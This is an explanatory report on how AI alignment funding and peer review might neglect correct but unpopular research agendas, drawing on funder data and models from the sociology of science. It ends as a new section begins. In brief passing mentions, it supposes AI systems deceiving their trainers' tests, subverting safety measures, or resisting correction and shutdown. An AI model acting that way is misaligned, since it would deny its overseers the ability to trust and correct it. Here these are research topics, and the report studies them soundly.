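# How alignment funders and reviewers can avoid suppressing unfashionable but correct research agendas

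## How alignment research is funded and reviewed, and how a correct idea can be lost

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, without harmful side effects, and how to keep them under human control. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, a notice from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines it in similar terms and explains that it is needed because methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety, a slightly wider category, has about 600 full-time workers. These workers disagree about what the problem is, and funders have to decide which of them to pay before anyone knows who is right. A funder can therefore deny money to a correct idea because few people like it, or pay for years of unpopular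 work that turns out to be wrong.

What these researchers disagree over is mostly research agendas. An agenda is a connected programme of work resting on a view of what the problem is and how it could be solved. Here are three, the first two as Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) describes them and the last from UK AISI's notice:

- Iterative alignment keeps adjusting models through training, on the assumption that language models are not very dangerous and that things change smoothly as they grow.
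- AI control assumes that the first very powerful systems will be misaligned and will try to subvert safety measures, and looks for ways to get useful work out of them anyway.
- Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, treats agency itself as a source of danger and trains a system that checks hypotheses with as little agency as possible.

A researcher who accepts the assumption behind AI control will think iterative alignment gives false comfort, since a deceptive model could learn to pass its trainers' tests. One who accepts the assumption behind iterative alignment may well think Scientist AI is a detour. If either reviews the other's grant proposal, the score will reflect the reviewer's view of the problem as well as the quality of the plan.

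A paradigm partly protects older sciences from this. It is the set of shared assumptions, methods and standards by which a field decides what counts as good work. Alignment has pieces of several paradigms. The website of Arb's review, also called *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), sorts agendas by which "orthodox" problems they address and explains that "orthodox" refers to one particular view of the field.

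### The gates and who keeps them

The most visible way funders select research is the open grant call. UK AISI runs one such fund, the Alignment Project, with a group of companies, charities and other governments. Its first round drew more than 800 applications. The institute judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then read the full proposals in depth, and 60 received grants. More than nine in ten rejections therefore came at the first stage, before that review. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million, and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

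Most philanthropic money moves differently: a grantmaker goes looking for people to fund. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) profiles the main funders as of 1 November 2026, roughly from largest to smallest:

- Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the biggest, and Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz supply most of its money.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has no application route for safety work.
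- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and finds most of its grants through its own research.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, funds work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, and does not respond to most proposals.
- The Astralis Foundation pools the money of more than a dozen donors, mainly for safety and governance work in Europe and Asia.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz, on the advice of part-time recommenders.
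- Lightcone Commons, which began in July 2026, runs a similar process with about fifteen evaluators.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund fills urgent gaps on behalf of several donors and has no open application.
- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds mostly academics through occasional calls.
- BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, makes small, fast grants to new people and projects.
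- The GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September 2026, backs individuals and young organisations.
- Manifund hosts public proposals that anyone can fund.
- The Transformative AI Fund makes early-stage grants, and in August 2026 replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024.

The bulletin lists none of the top five funders as accepting general applications. Coefficient has open calls, but they are for training programmes, events and founders of new organisations. Someone with an unusual technical idea whom these funders don't know will mostly be applying to smaller ones.

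At many of these funders, one or two people can approve a grant. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant there now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. SFF has around 40 "Speculators", each with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to approve grants from. Manifund's regranting programme similarly gives several individuals their own budgets to award without a committee's consent. Under such rules, one enthusiast can be enough to get a project funded. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes how four people gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. Manifund chose this example while raising money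 for the programme, and it shows that a bigger funder came to agree, but not that the agenda is correct. Where a funder takes no applications, though, one uninterested investigator may also be enough to prevent a grant. Coefficient also expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, to leave room for its biggest priorities.

AI companies are also gatekeepers, because they own the strongest models and choose whom to hire to study them. Arb Research estimates that safety staff make up less than 5% of the workforce at each of the five large companies it profiles. Researchers who are hired may still be constrained in what they study. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an anonymous former OpenAI employee says that policy, communications and legal staff comb through papers for unflattering implications, and that people choose their projects with this in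 mind. That is one person's account, and Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying nearly the opposite, that researchers work on what they like and he can rarely assign them anything.

Many people enter the field through a fellowship such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, 804 reached the mentors and 126 received offers. A language model grades the applications before the mentors see them. On the empirical track, research skills make up half of the composite score, and MATS multiplies that half by 0.6 if the applicant's experience is distant from the research groups they chose. An applicant with perfect marks and a distant background therefore scores 0.80, while one with perfect marks and a close background scores 1.00. This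 discount applies to people rather than ideas and may be sensible, but outsiders are one source of unusual ideas. The mentors who then rank the remaining applicants belong to groups such as Anthropic's alignment team, Redwood Research and LawZero, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, so a newcomer with their own agenda needs a mentor willing to accept it. The procedure is also noisy. Application features explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort (MATS, 2026).

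Research is reviewed again when it is submitted for publication. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers (24.52%) in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Volunteer reviewers score the papers, but the judgement of area chairs, who weigh the reviews against each other, "largely determines" the programme, according to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026). Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel argue in *An alignment journal* that conferences lack suitable reviewers for some alignment work, and that papers which do not raise a score on an accepted benchmark have a poor chance. They have an interest in this view because they are founding a competitor, the Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in September 2026. It wants theorems, frameworks and precise conceptual arguments,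 does not require strict novelty, and declines benchmark papers without review. Because the field lacks a shared paradigm, a normal paper at one venue is inadmissible at the other. Mainstream conferences are still open to alignment work. For example, AAAI, a general AI conference, set a separate timetable for alignment papers at its 2026 meeting.

Much alignment work skips all this and appears on LessWrong, a discussion site of the rationalist community, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Anyone can read the Forum, but to become members, authors must earn the trust of existing members, usually with good posts on LessWrong; a job in alignment is not enough. Members' posts still compete for scarce attention, which MacKinlay and Riedel think trends and hype misdirect.

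Several of these organizations share donors, staff or advisers. Moskovitz's money funds Coefficient, nearly half of SFF's main 2026 round and part of Lightcone Commons. The head of the Transformative AI Fund also evaluates for Lightcone Commons, and the founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes how Coefficient's technical safety team takes on MATS fellows, who co-lead grant investigations. An idea that these people dislike may therefore meet the same objection at several organizations.

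### Novel, risky, unpopular, wrong

People who complain that funders are too conservative often confuse four properties of research. Novelty is how far work departs from existing work, and people who study it usually measure it by unusual combinations of topics, keywords or cited journals. Risk is uncertainty about whether a project will succeed. An agenda is heterodox, or unpopular, if most influential people in the field think it mistaken or unpromising at the time. An agenda is wrong if its view of the problem is false or its solution would not work, regardless of what people think of it.

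Research is often novel or risky without being unfashionable. The Alignment Project funded Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, of Stanford, to test a new training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. It may fail at scale, but a panel of experts approved the project, so it was hardly heterodox. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing, has been both popular and risky. *Transformer* describes a surge of interest in it and Google DeepMind's retreat from part of its own work.

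Heterodox ideas can also be old. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago, but the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe". Over those years the idea became less novel but stayed about as unpopular. A funder who rewards novelty may therefore still turn down every heterodox proposal. Alignment later became fashionable in computer science departments, but that did not settle whether any particular agenda was right. Heterodoxy also depends on the group, so a paper can be orthodox on the Alignment Forum and heterodox at NeurIPS at the same time.

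### Four ways to lose a correct idea

A false positive occurs when funders or reviewers support work that is not correct and valuable, and a false negative occurs when they fail to support work that is. Funders learn about their false positives because grantees report on disappointing projects, but they seldom learn about false negatives. Outright rejections are the easiest false negatives to count, but there are other kinds.

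A project can be rejected even if no reviewer disliked the idea. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, a small scheme hosted by Manifund, received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but only 33 projects received money, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round.

Researchers can also win a grant that is too small to test their idea. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that do not resist correction or shutdown. Its first round divided $132,000 among eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500 each, which is enough to start a project.

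A correct idea can also be lost after it is published if the people who need it don't read it. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering methods already in the academic literature.

In the last kind of loss, the author expects a refusal and never proposes the idea. The former OpenAI employee asked about work that might never clear review, "Why would I pour all this time into it?" An archive of rejected proposals won't include such ideas, so any count of lost ideas based on it will be too low.

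### A penalty of half a point

Suppose reviewers mark unpopular proposals down a little. (Whether they do is a matter for experiments and grant records.) How much would it matter?

Take a funder who ranks proposals by score and funds the top 10%. To keep the arithmetic simple, let nearly all proposals be equally good, with scores that differ only because reviewers differ. The scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cutoff for the top 10% is 1.28. A proposal whose merit is *m* standard deviations above average, and which carries a penalty *p*, gets funded with probability 1 − Φ(1.28 − *m* + *p*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution lying below *x*. With a penalty of 0.5:

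| Merit of the proposal | Chance without penalty | Chance with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10% | 4% |
| One standard deviation better | 39% | 22% |
| Two standard deviations better | 76% | 59% |

Reviewers in this model ordinarily disagree by more than half a point, so the panel might not notice a difference that small. But it still cuts a clearly better proposal's chance of being funded by almost half.

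When a proposal faces several reviews, the effect of the penalty depends on whether it must pass all of them or only one. If the better proposal must pass two in a row, such as a grant review and then a conference review, the penalty lowers its chance from 15% to 5%. If it needs only one yes from three funders who judge independently, the penalty lowers its chance from 77% to 52%, which is still better than the chance of an unpenalised proposal with only one funder to ask. This advantage shrinks if the three funders consult the same advisers.

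### Why lowering the bar is expensive

Dropping the penalty on unpopular proposals would lead funders to support more correct ideas but also more wrong ones, and the ratio depends heavily on the base rate, the share of such proposals that are correct. Suppose 2% of 1,000 unpopular proposals, or 20, are correct, and that correct ones look one standard deviation better to reviewers while the rest look average. With the penalty, the funder supports about 4 correct proposals and 37 wrong ones. Without it, the funder supports about 8 correct and 98 wrong. The change adds three or four successes and 61 failures, or roughly 18 failures per success. If 20% of the unpopular proposals were correct, it would add about one and a half failures per success.

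A reviewer can defend the penalty as sound inference. In this model, each extra half point of score multiplies the odds that a proposal is correct by about 1.65 (the square root of *e*, from the ratio of the two bell curves). So if 10% of popular proposals and 6.3% of unpopular ones are correct, a half-point penalty makes proposals that just qualify for funding equally likely to be correct in both groups. If the rates are 10% and 2%, the penalty should be about 1.7 points. The defence fails if the low base rate merely reflects the field's dislike, or if reviewers have already lowered the score because the idea seemed implausible and the funder then discounts it again. It also ignores how valuable a correct idea would be. One correct agenda that nobody else is pursuing might justify funding 18 failures and losing the popular projects those grants displaced.

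In theory, the funder could rescue correct proposals more cheaply by keeping the penalty and having reviewers get better at telling good unpopular work from bad. If correct proposals stood out by two standard deviations instead of one, the funder would support about 12 of the 20 correct proposals and still only 37 of the wrong ones.

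## Models of how a research community neglects a better idea

A half-point penalty is a bias in individual reviewers. A community can also neglect a better idea when every reviewer is fair and every researcher sensible, because a choice that makes sense for one person can be bad for the group. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of how this happens. Most are very simple, with two competing ideas, a few interchangeable researchers and a rule for choosing between the ideas. They can't show how often real fields go wrong, but they show what would have to be true for a field to go wrong in a given way.

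### Too many people on the best method

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so everyone uses it. But only guessing and model building would have succeeded, so the chemists never find the structure.

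Kitcher gives each method a ceiling *p*, which is its chance of success with unlimited labour. With *n* people working on it, the chance is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *k* measures how fast the method responds to extra people. The first few people add a lot and later ones add less. If there are *N* people in all, the community's chance is highest when one more person would add the same amount to either method. Setting the two marginal returns equal gives

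*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

people on the better method. Some people should therefore work on the worse method whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. This is easier to satisfy if the workforce is large, if the methods respond quickly, or if their ceilings are close.

Suppose there are 20 researchers, *k* = 0.1, and the ceilings are 60% for the better method and 30% for the other. If all 20 use the better method, the twentieth adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of success, whereas the first person on the other method would add 2.9. The best split is 13 and 7, which raises the community's chance from 52% to 59%. Assigning one person to the other method would be worthwhile even if its ceiling were only 9%.

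Those seven people don't have to believe in the method they work on. Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it. Someone who only wants to be right themselves should pursue the theory they believe, but someone who wants the community to succeed may pursue one they think is worse. A reviewer can likewise think an agenda is probably wrong and still want somebody to work on it.

Ambition can partly replace this sort of altruism. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone on the successful method is equally likely to be the winner. Each researcher then compares the methods by dividing each one's chance of success by the number of people on it, so crowding makes a method less attractive. In the example, prize-seekers split 18 and 2, which gives the community a 56% chance of success. Kitcher shows that if the chances of success rise faster with added labour, prize-seekers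 split roughly in proportion to the methods' ceilings, which here would be the ideal 13 and 7. Michael Strevens builds on this in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Scientists give almost all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and Strevens explains this rule as a way to distribute resources among research programmes to society's benefit.

Prizes stop drawing researchers to a neglected method if the method needs several people before it produces much. Kitcher also considers this case, in which a method's chance of success rises slowly with the first few people, then quickly, and then levels off. Suppose each of two methods needs six people to reach its maximum chance. The community's best chance is now 90%, with at least six people on each method, because Kitcher assumes that the two can't both succeed and so their chances add up. But if all 20 researchers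 start on the better method, each has a 3% chance of the prize. Anyone who switched alone would have 2.2%, so nobody switches and the community's chance stays at 60%. Two people who switched together would have 3.9% each, so Kitcher sees some use in laboratory heads who can move a whole group at once. A funder who gives an unpopular agenda one small grant may be paying for too few people to produce much.

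Kitcher's model assumes that researchers know the ceiling of each method, how each responds to labour, and what their colleagues are doing. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly weakening two key assumptions produces qualitatively different behaviour in both Kitcher's and Strevens's models, according to Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that Strevens's account assumes findings will replicate, while the priority rule discourages anyone from checking them. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2020) argue that the rule's effects depend on how news of a discovery travels, and that the rule can disadvantage some people. An outsider who makes a discovery first but has few readers may never receive the credit that was meant to attract them.

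The case for splitting is also weaker when the choice is between theories. Here Kitcher supposes that a community gains *u*₁ if everyone works on a theory that turns out to be true and loses *u*₁ if it turns out to be false. If the community splits, it gains a smaller amount, *u*₂, if the true theory overcomes its current difficulties, which happens with probability *p*. Splitting is better when *pu*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁, where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true. Splitting is therefore easier to justify when the theories are about equally probable than when one is a long shot. For example, if *p* is one half and *u*₂ is half of *u*₁, the community should split when the probabilities are 55% and 45%, but not when they are 90% and 10%.

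### A better method that nobody tries

Real researchers have to learn a method's odds of success by trying it. Kevin Zollman models this as a two-armed bandit problem. As Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor explain in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), each researcher repeatedly chooses between method A, whose success rate everyone knows, and method B, whose success rate is unknown. For each batch of trials, researchers use whichever method they currently think is better, and never try one just to learn about it. They then update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

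Suppose method A succeeds 50% of the time and method B 60%, but everyone thinks B succeeds 45% of the time, so everyone uses A. Results from A carry no information about B, so the estimate for B stays at 45% however long people keep using A.

A short test of B could correct this mistake. Suppose the estimate of 45% carries as much weight as 20 earlier trials with 9 successes. Twenty new trials of B would give 12 successes on average, which would raise the estimate to 21 out of 40, or 52.5%, and everyone would switch. The chance of at least 12 successes, the number needed, is about 60%. The group would expect to lose only one success by running the test, since they expect nine from B and ten from A. Switching would gain ten successes in every hundred trials from then on.

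A community can fall into this trap even after starting well. Suppose two researchers use B and each estimates its success rate at 11 out of 20, or 55%, while the rest use A. Each runs ten trials, and one gets three successes while the other gets five. If they share their results, both now estimate 19 out of 40, or 47.5%, and both abandon B for good. If they don't, the one with three successes gives up, but the other estimates 16 out of 30, or 53%, and keeps producing data that may later persuade colleagues who hear of it.

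This is why Zollman found that sparse networks did better. In a ring, where each researcher hears from only two neighbours, the group settled on the better method more often than when everyone heard from everyone, though it took longer. Sparse networks help by creating transient diversity, meaning that people disagree for long enough to give the better method a fair trial. Stubborn researchers can provide it too. But the disagreement has to end eventually, and when Zollman made researchers both stubborn and poorly connected, they often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds.

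Advising scientists to talk less on this basis would be rash, because Zollman had made the two methods extremely hard to tell apart, with success rates of 50.1% for B and 50% for A. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations under a wider range of conditions. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when B's rate was 51%, and vanished at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained little from the ring. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, the complete network found the better method 99.12% of the time in an average of 20 rounds, while the ring found it every time but took 1,977 rounds. The ring was never less accurate, but it helped noticeably only when there were few researchers, little data and almost no difference between the methods. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues would rather have people keep investigating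 a theory that looks unpromising, or require stronger evidence for dropping one, than limit communication. Zollman (2025), in a review of the field, calls the relationship between network structure and belief "quite complex".

The example of B at 60% lies far outside the range where the network matters, yet the community is stuck because everyone begins with the same low estimate of B. Researchers in the simulations begin with random beliefs, so in a group of ten the chance that nobody starts out preferring B is only 1 in 1,024. A bigger field or a bigger difference between methods won't get B adopted if everyone took their first opinion from the same few people. For a funder, how independently researchers formed their first views may therefore matter more than how much they talk to each other.

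### Waiting for someone else to explore

Zollman assumes that nobody explores. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) offer a reason in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*. Results are public, so a researcher learns as much from a colleague's risky experiment as from their own, without taking the risk. As *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) summarises the argument, every scientist should want to avoid risky experiments and let others do them. Kummerfeld and Zollman use this argument to question the common presumption that scientists do best when institutions leave them alone.

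Suppose any of eight researchers could test B with effort worth one unit. The test has a 5% chance of showing that B is better, which would be worth ten units to each of them. The expected value of the test is then four units to the group but only half a unit to the person who runs it, which is too little to justify the effort. If the chance is 20% instead, the expected value to each researcher is two units. Each would run the test if they were alone, but would rather one of the other seven did. If they decide independently, each volunteering with the probability that makes volunteering and waiting equally good in expectation, there is a 45% chance that nobody runs the test. With two researchers the chance is 25%, so the problem gets worse as the field grows.

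Kummerfeld and Zollman also simulated different rates of exploration. Eight researchers use whichever method has given the best results so far, but with a small probability they try the other. The worse method always scores 0. The better one averages 1 with a standard deviation of 9, so it often looks worse. The ring did better when researchers rarely explored, but the complete network did better when they explored often, because they were unlikely to all give up on the better method at once and had more to gain from sharing results. Rosenstock and colleagues found that both effects shrank when the better method had a higher average or varied less. Kummerfeld and Zollman suggest that encouraging scientists to take up unpopular, risky work can help the whole community.

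Strevens would expect less free riding than this, because a scientist who waits for someone else to run the experiment also gives up the credit. Prize-seekers spread out because they have to share the prize with everyone using the same method, while free riders hold back because they get the information anyway. Which tendency is stronger depends on how much of a discovery's value goes to the discoverer. A mathematician who proves a famous theorem gets much of that value. Someone who spends two years showing that an unpopular approach doesn't work saves everyone else the trouble but will probably get little credit.

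Caution could also spread without anyone reasoning this way. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* treats research groups as a population under selection, in which successful groups train students who found their own groups. A group that does risky work can have a big success and train many students. But a lucky breakthrough is hard to repeat, so those students may inherit the approach without the success, while students of a more cautious group can continue a project that already works.

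### Fields whose tests have low power

In the models above, a community can neglect a better idea even when its judges are unbiased. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018) add a small bias and examine when it can keep a false paradigm alive in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*. In their model, each tenured scientist holds either the better or the worse of two paradigms and trains students in it. A tenured scientist drawn at random then decides whether each student gets tenure.

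The outcome depends on homophily and power. Homophily is the tendency to favour people like oneself, in this case people who share one's paradigm. Power is the probability that an unbiased evaluator rejects a candidate from the worse paradigm. The term comes from statistics, where a test's power is its chance of rejecting a false hypothesis. Unbiased evaluators also reject candidates from the better paradigm, with probability α. In a low-power field, the two rejection rates are close because the quality of someone's work reveals little about whether their paradigm is right.

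Write β for the probability that an unbiased evaluator accepts a candidate from the worse paradigm, so that power is 1 − β. Let σ be the share of tenured scientists who hold the better paradigm, and ε the strength of the bias. A candidate from the better paradigm meets an ally with probability σ, who rejects them with probability (1 − ε)α, and otherwise meets an opponent, who rejects them with probability (1 + ε)α. On average, then, their chance of rejection is α(1 + ε − 2εσ). In the same way, a candidate from the worse paradigm has a chance of acceptance of β(1 + ε − 2εσ). The better paradigm gains ground when its candidates have the higher chance of acceptance:

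1 − (α + β)(1 + ε − 2εσ) > 0

Solving for σ gives the share that the better paradigm needs in order to grow:

σ* = ½ [1 − (1 − α − β) / (ε(α + β))]

The better paradigm takes over the field if it starts above this share and dies out if it starts below it. If the formula gives zero or less, which happens when power is at least α + ε/(1 + ε), the better paradigm takes over from any starting point.

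Suppose that unbiased evaluators reject 50% of candidates from the better paradigm and 60% from the worse one, and that ε is 0.2. The threshold is then 22%. If only 10% of tenured scientists hold the better paradigm, its candidates get tenure 42% of the time and candidates from the worse one 46%, even though candidates from the better paradigm do better work on average. The table gives the threshold for other values, keeping α at 50%.

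| Power | Share needed with bias of 0.1 | Share needed with bias of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 40% | 45% |
| 55% | 24% | 37% |
| 60% | any | 22% |
| 65% | any | 6% |
| 70% | any | any |

The economist Milton Friedman argued that a lack of experimental evidence slows the weeding out of false theories but doesn't prevent it. In this model, he is right if nobody is biased, but with even a little homophily and weak enough tests, the false theory can win permanently.

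A field may have low power because good tests don't exist, or because the people who control careers don't use them. Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate the lack of tests with Copernicus, who put the sun at the centre of the planets' orbits in 1543 and won few converts for almost a century. His theory spread quickly once Galileo's telescopes had shown the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus. Doctors had better tests but disregarded them. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis found that pneumonia patients bled early died at a rate 76% higher than those bled later, yet a leading textbook still recommended local bloodletting in 1942. In 1961 George Crile published figures suggesting that radical mastectomy saved no more lives than far less invasive surgery. Seven years later, radical mastectomy still made up 86% of breast cancer operations in the United States. Young surgeons qualified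 by showing that they could do the operation, regardless of the evidence against it.

These cases show that a research community can neglect a better idea, but not how often this happens, because Akerlof and Michaillat chose them knowing which side was right. Their model is also more pessimistic than reality in assuming that tenured researchers never change their minds. They checked that the result holds when committees make the decisions, when adherents of the better paradigm are the more biased side, and when those adherents train more students. They think the model could also apply to grants and journals, since people who win grants and publish papers go on to review other people's proposals and papers.

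If so, the model is encouraging for a funder who can't tell which paradigm is better. The share above which the better paradigm grows without help is always below one half. In the example, a funder who raised that paradigm's share from 10% to 25% could then stop, and it would keep growing. If the funder raised a worse paradigm to 25% by mistake, the money would be wasted, but the paradigm would shrink again once the funding ended, because it would need more than 78% of the field to take over. The funder could instead improve the tests. If the better paradigm had a 10% share, raising the power of the tests from 60% to about 64% would be enough to make that share grow. This report later considers whether alignment is a low-power field.

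### Judging a plan and judging a result

Journals judge the results of finished research (ex post review), while grant panels judge proposals before the work begins (ex ante review). Gross and Bergstrom (2021) show in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* that this difference affects which projects researchers choose, even if all the reviewers are honest and competent.

If an experiment is valuable insofar as it changes beliefs, its expected value is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the value of the change in belief it would cause. People who disagree about the probabilities will therefore disagree about the experiment's expected value.

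Their example is a definitive test for life on Mars. Seventy per cent of scientists are sure there is none, and the other 30% are sure there is. Learning the answer is worth 1 to those who turn out to be wrong and nothing to the rest. A scientist who is sure there is life expects the published result to surprise 70% of colleagues, and so values the experiment at 0.7. A scientist who is sure there is none values it at 0.3. Grant reviewers who ask what they themselves would learn all value it at zero, because they are sure they already know the answer. If they ask what their colleagues would learn, they value it at 0.42 on average, since 70% of them value it at 0.3 and 30% at 0.7.

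Milder disagreements have the same effect. Suppose a researcher gives a claim a 90% chance of being true and every reviewer gives it 20%. On one of Gross and Bergstrom's measures, the value of learning the truth is the square of the distance between the truth and one's prior belief. The researcher expects a definitive experiment to be worth 0.9 × 0.8² + 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.58 to the reviewers, but the reviewers expect only 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. They all expect 0.25 from another question that everyone considers a coin toss. The researcher therefore does better with the unorthodox question when seeking a publication and with the coin toss when seeking a grant. The unorthodox question's advantage in publishing is limited if the experiment is noisy, because reviewers who are nearly certain will dismiss a surprising result as a fluke.

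The reviewers may be right. If 20% of claims like this one turn out to be true, the experiment is worth 0.16 on average and the researcher is overconfident. If 90% do, it is worth 0.58 and the panel is turning down excellent work. With ex post review, nobody has to settle this in advance, but somebody must already have paid for the experiment. Prizes and retrospective funding have the same problem.

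Gross and Bergstrom also cite a survey of scientists who had received COVID-19 money from Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme. 78% said that with steadier funding and no constraints on its use, they would change their research direction "a lot", and 44% said they would pursue hypotheses that others think unlikely. These answers are hypothetical, but they fit the idea that scientists propose more cautious research than they would like to do.

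A funder could ask reviewers how much the field would learn from a project instead of how much they would learn themselves. According to the model, this would help proposals that could settle a dispute between two camps. It would not help a lone dissenter, because if every reviewer thinks the claim has a 20% chance of being true, both questions have the same answer. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on how to interpret the evidence, which is doubtful in alignment, which lacks a shared paradigm.

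### Which assumptions data can test

Some of these assumptions are about how people behave, and researchers can check them. Grant records and experiments on reviewers can show whether evaluators favour people who share their views. Researchers could survey people working on alignment about how promising they find each agenda, and compare the answers of those who had the same mentors to see how independent their opinions are. Funders could check whether agendas with one or two people ever produce much, or whether they need a critical mass. Laboratory experiments can test the effects of communication. Rosenstock and colleagues cite one by Mason, Jones and Goldstone, in which less connected groups seemed to do better at the harder searches.

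Testing other assumptions requires knowing which idea is better, which nobody knows while the dispute is live. Nobody can measure the ceiling of an agenda that no one has pursued, or B's success rate if everyone uses A. Power is just as hard to estimate, because that requires knowing which candidates held false views. Historians can try to estimate it for old disputes, but they will miss those in which the false paradigm won and is still accepted, because these look exactly like disputes in which the true one won.

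Agreement between reviewers is a partial substitute. If two independent panels score the same proposals and their scores barely correlate, a single panel's scores can't separate good agendas from bad ones very well. But close agreement wouldn't show that a field has high power, because reviewers who share a false paradigm also agree.

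## Experiments on how reviewers judge novel and unorthodox work

When a funder rejects an unusual proposal, the reviewers may have been biased or the proposal may have been bad, and a record of the decision doesn't reveal which. Experimenters can do better by choosing at random who reviews what, or by sending out manuscripts that differ in a single detail. The main experiments of this kind come from medicine and psychology. They bear on three mechanisms that could each lower an unorthodox proposal's score:

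- Experts see more flaws. Someone who knows a subject well notices problems that others miss, so the reviewers closest to a proposal score it lowest.
- Reviewers misread what lies outside their framework. They judge a new idea by rules that worked for older ones, and underrate it even if they have nothing to lose from its success.
- Reviewers defend their own view. They look harder for faults in work whose conclusions they dislike.

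These mechanisms need different remedies. Conflict-of-interest rules might restrain reviewers who defend their own view, but would not prevent honest misreading. Reviewers with closer expertise might misread less, but they would also find more flaws.

### Experts are harder on their own subject

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested the effect of evaluators' expertise in a real grant competition. A US medical school invited proposals for research on endocrine disease, with $2,500 for each of the twelve best and $1 million in seed grants to follow. It received 150 proposals, each about six pages long and by a single author. Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 of the school's researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals, for 2,130 evaluations in total. Evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1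 to 10. The process was triple-blind: evaluators didn't know who wrote the proposals or who else was evaluating them, and authors didn't know who evaluated their proposals.

Boudreau and colleagues measured the intellectual distance between each evaluator and proposal by comparing the subject keywords of the evaluator's publications with those a professional librarian had assigned to the proposal. Less overlap meant greater distance. The most distant evaluators scored proposals 1.1 points higher than the closest ones, or about 0.9 points higher after adjusting for how generously each evaluator scored in general. Evaluators were assigned at random, so the gap didn't arise because weaker proposals tended to go to closer experts.

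A gap of 1.1 points is about 0.4 standard deviations of the scores, nearly as large as the half-point penalty in the earlier example. But it doesn't obviously hurt heterodox agendas, because an agenda with few adherents will mostly get distant reviewers, who are more generous. A proposal is at a disadvantage when it goes to specialists while its competitors go to generalists. The effect may also depend on the setting, since grant records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) suggest that reviewers there prefer their own area.

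Experts whose own work is closer to a proposal might give it a lower score because they see more flaws, or because they want to hold back competitors. If competition were the reason, we would expect scores to drop suddenly for the very closest proposals, or senior and junior evaluators to score differently. Boudreau and colleagues instead found that scores rose in a straight line with distance, and that nearly all evaluators showed the same pattern. This is the best experimental support for the idea that closer experts see more flaws, but it is indirect because a score doesn't show which flaws the evaluator noticed.

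It is also unclear whether the harsher scores were more accurate. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals by the closest expert's score alone, the average proposal moved 32 places from its ordinary ranking. Much of this could be noise, since one person's score is less stable than an average of fourteen. But when they removed some of the noise by adjusting for each expert's general habits and distance, the two rankings differed even more among the best proposals. The researchers interpret this as a sign that experts see real differences that others miss, though they had no independent measure of quality to check this against.

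### Very novel proposals score lower, perhaps for good reason

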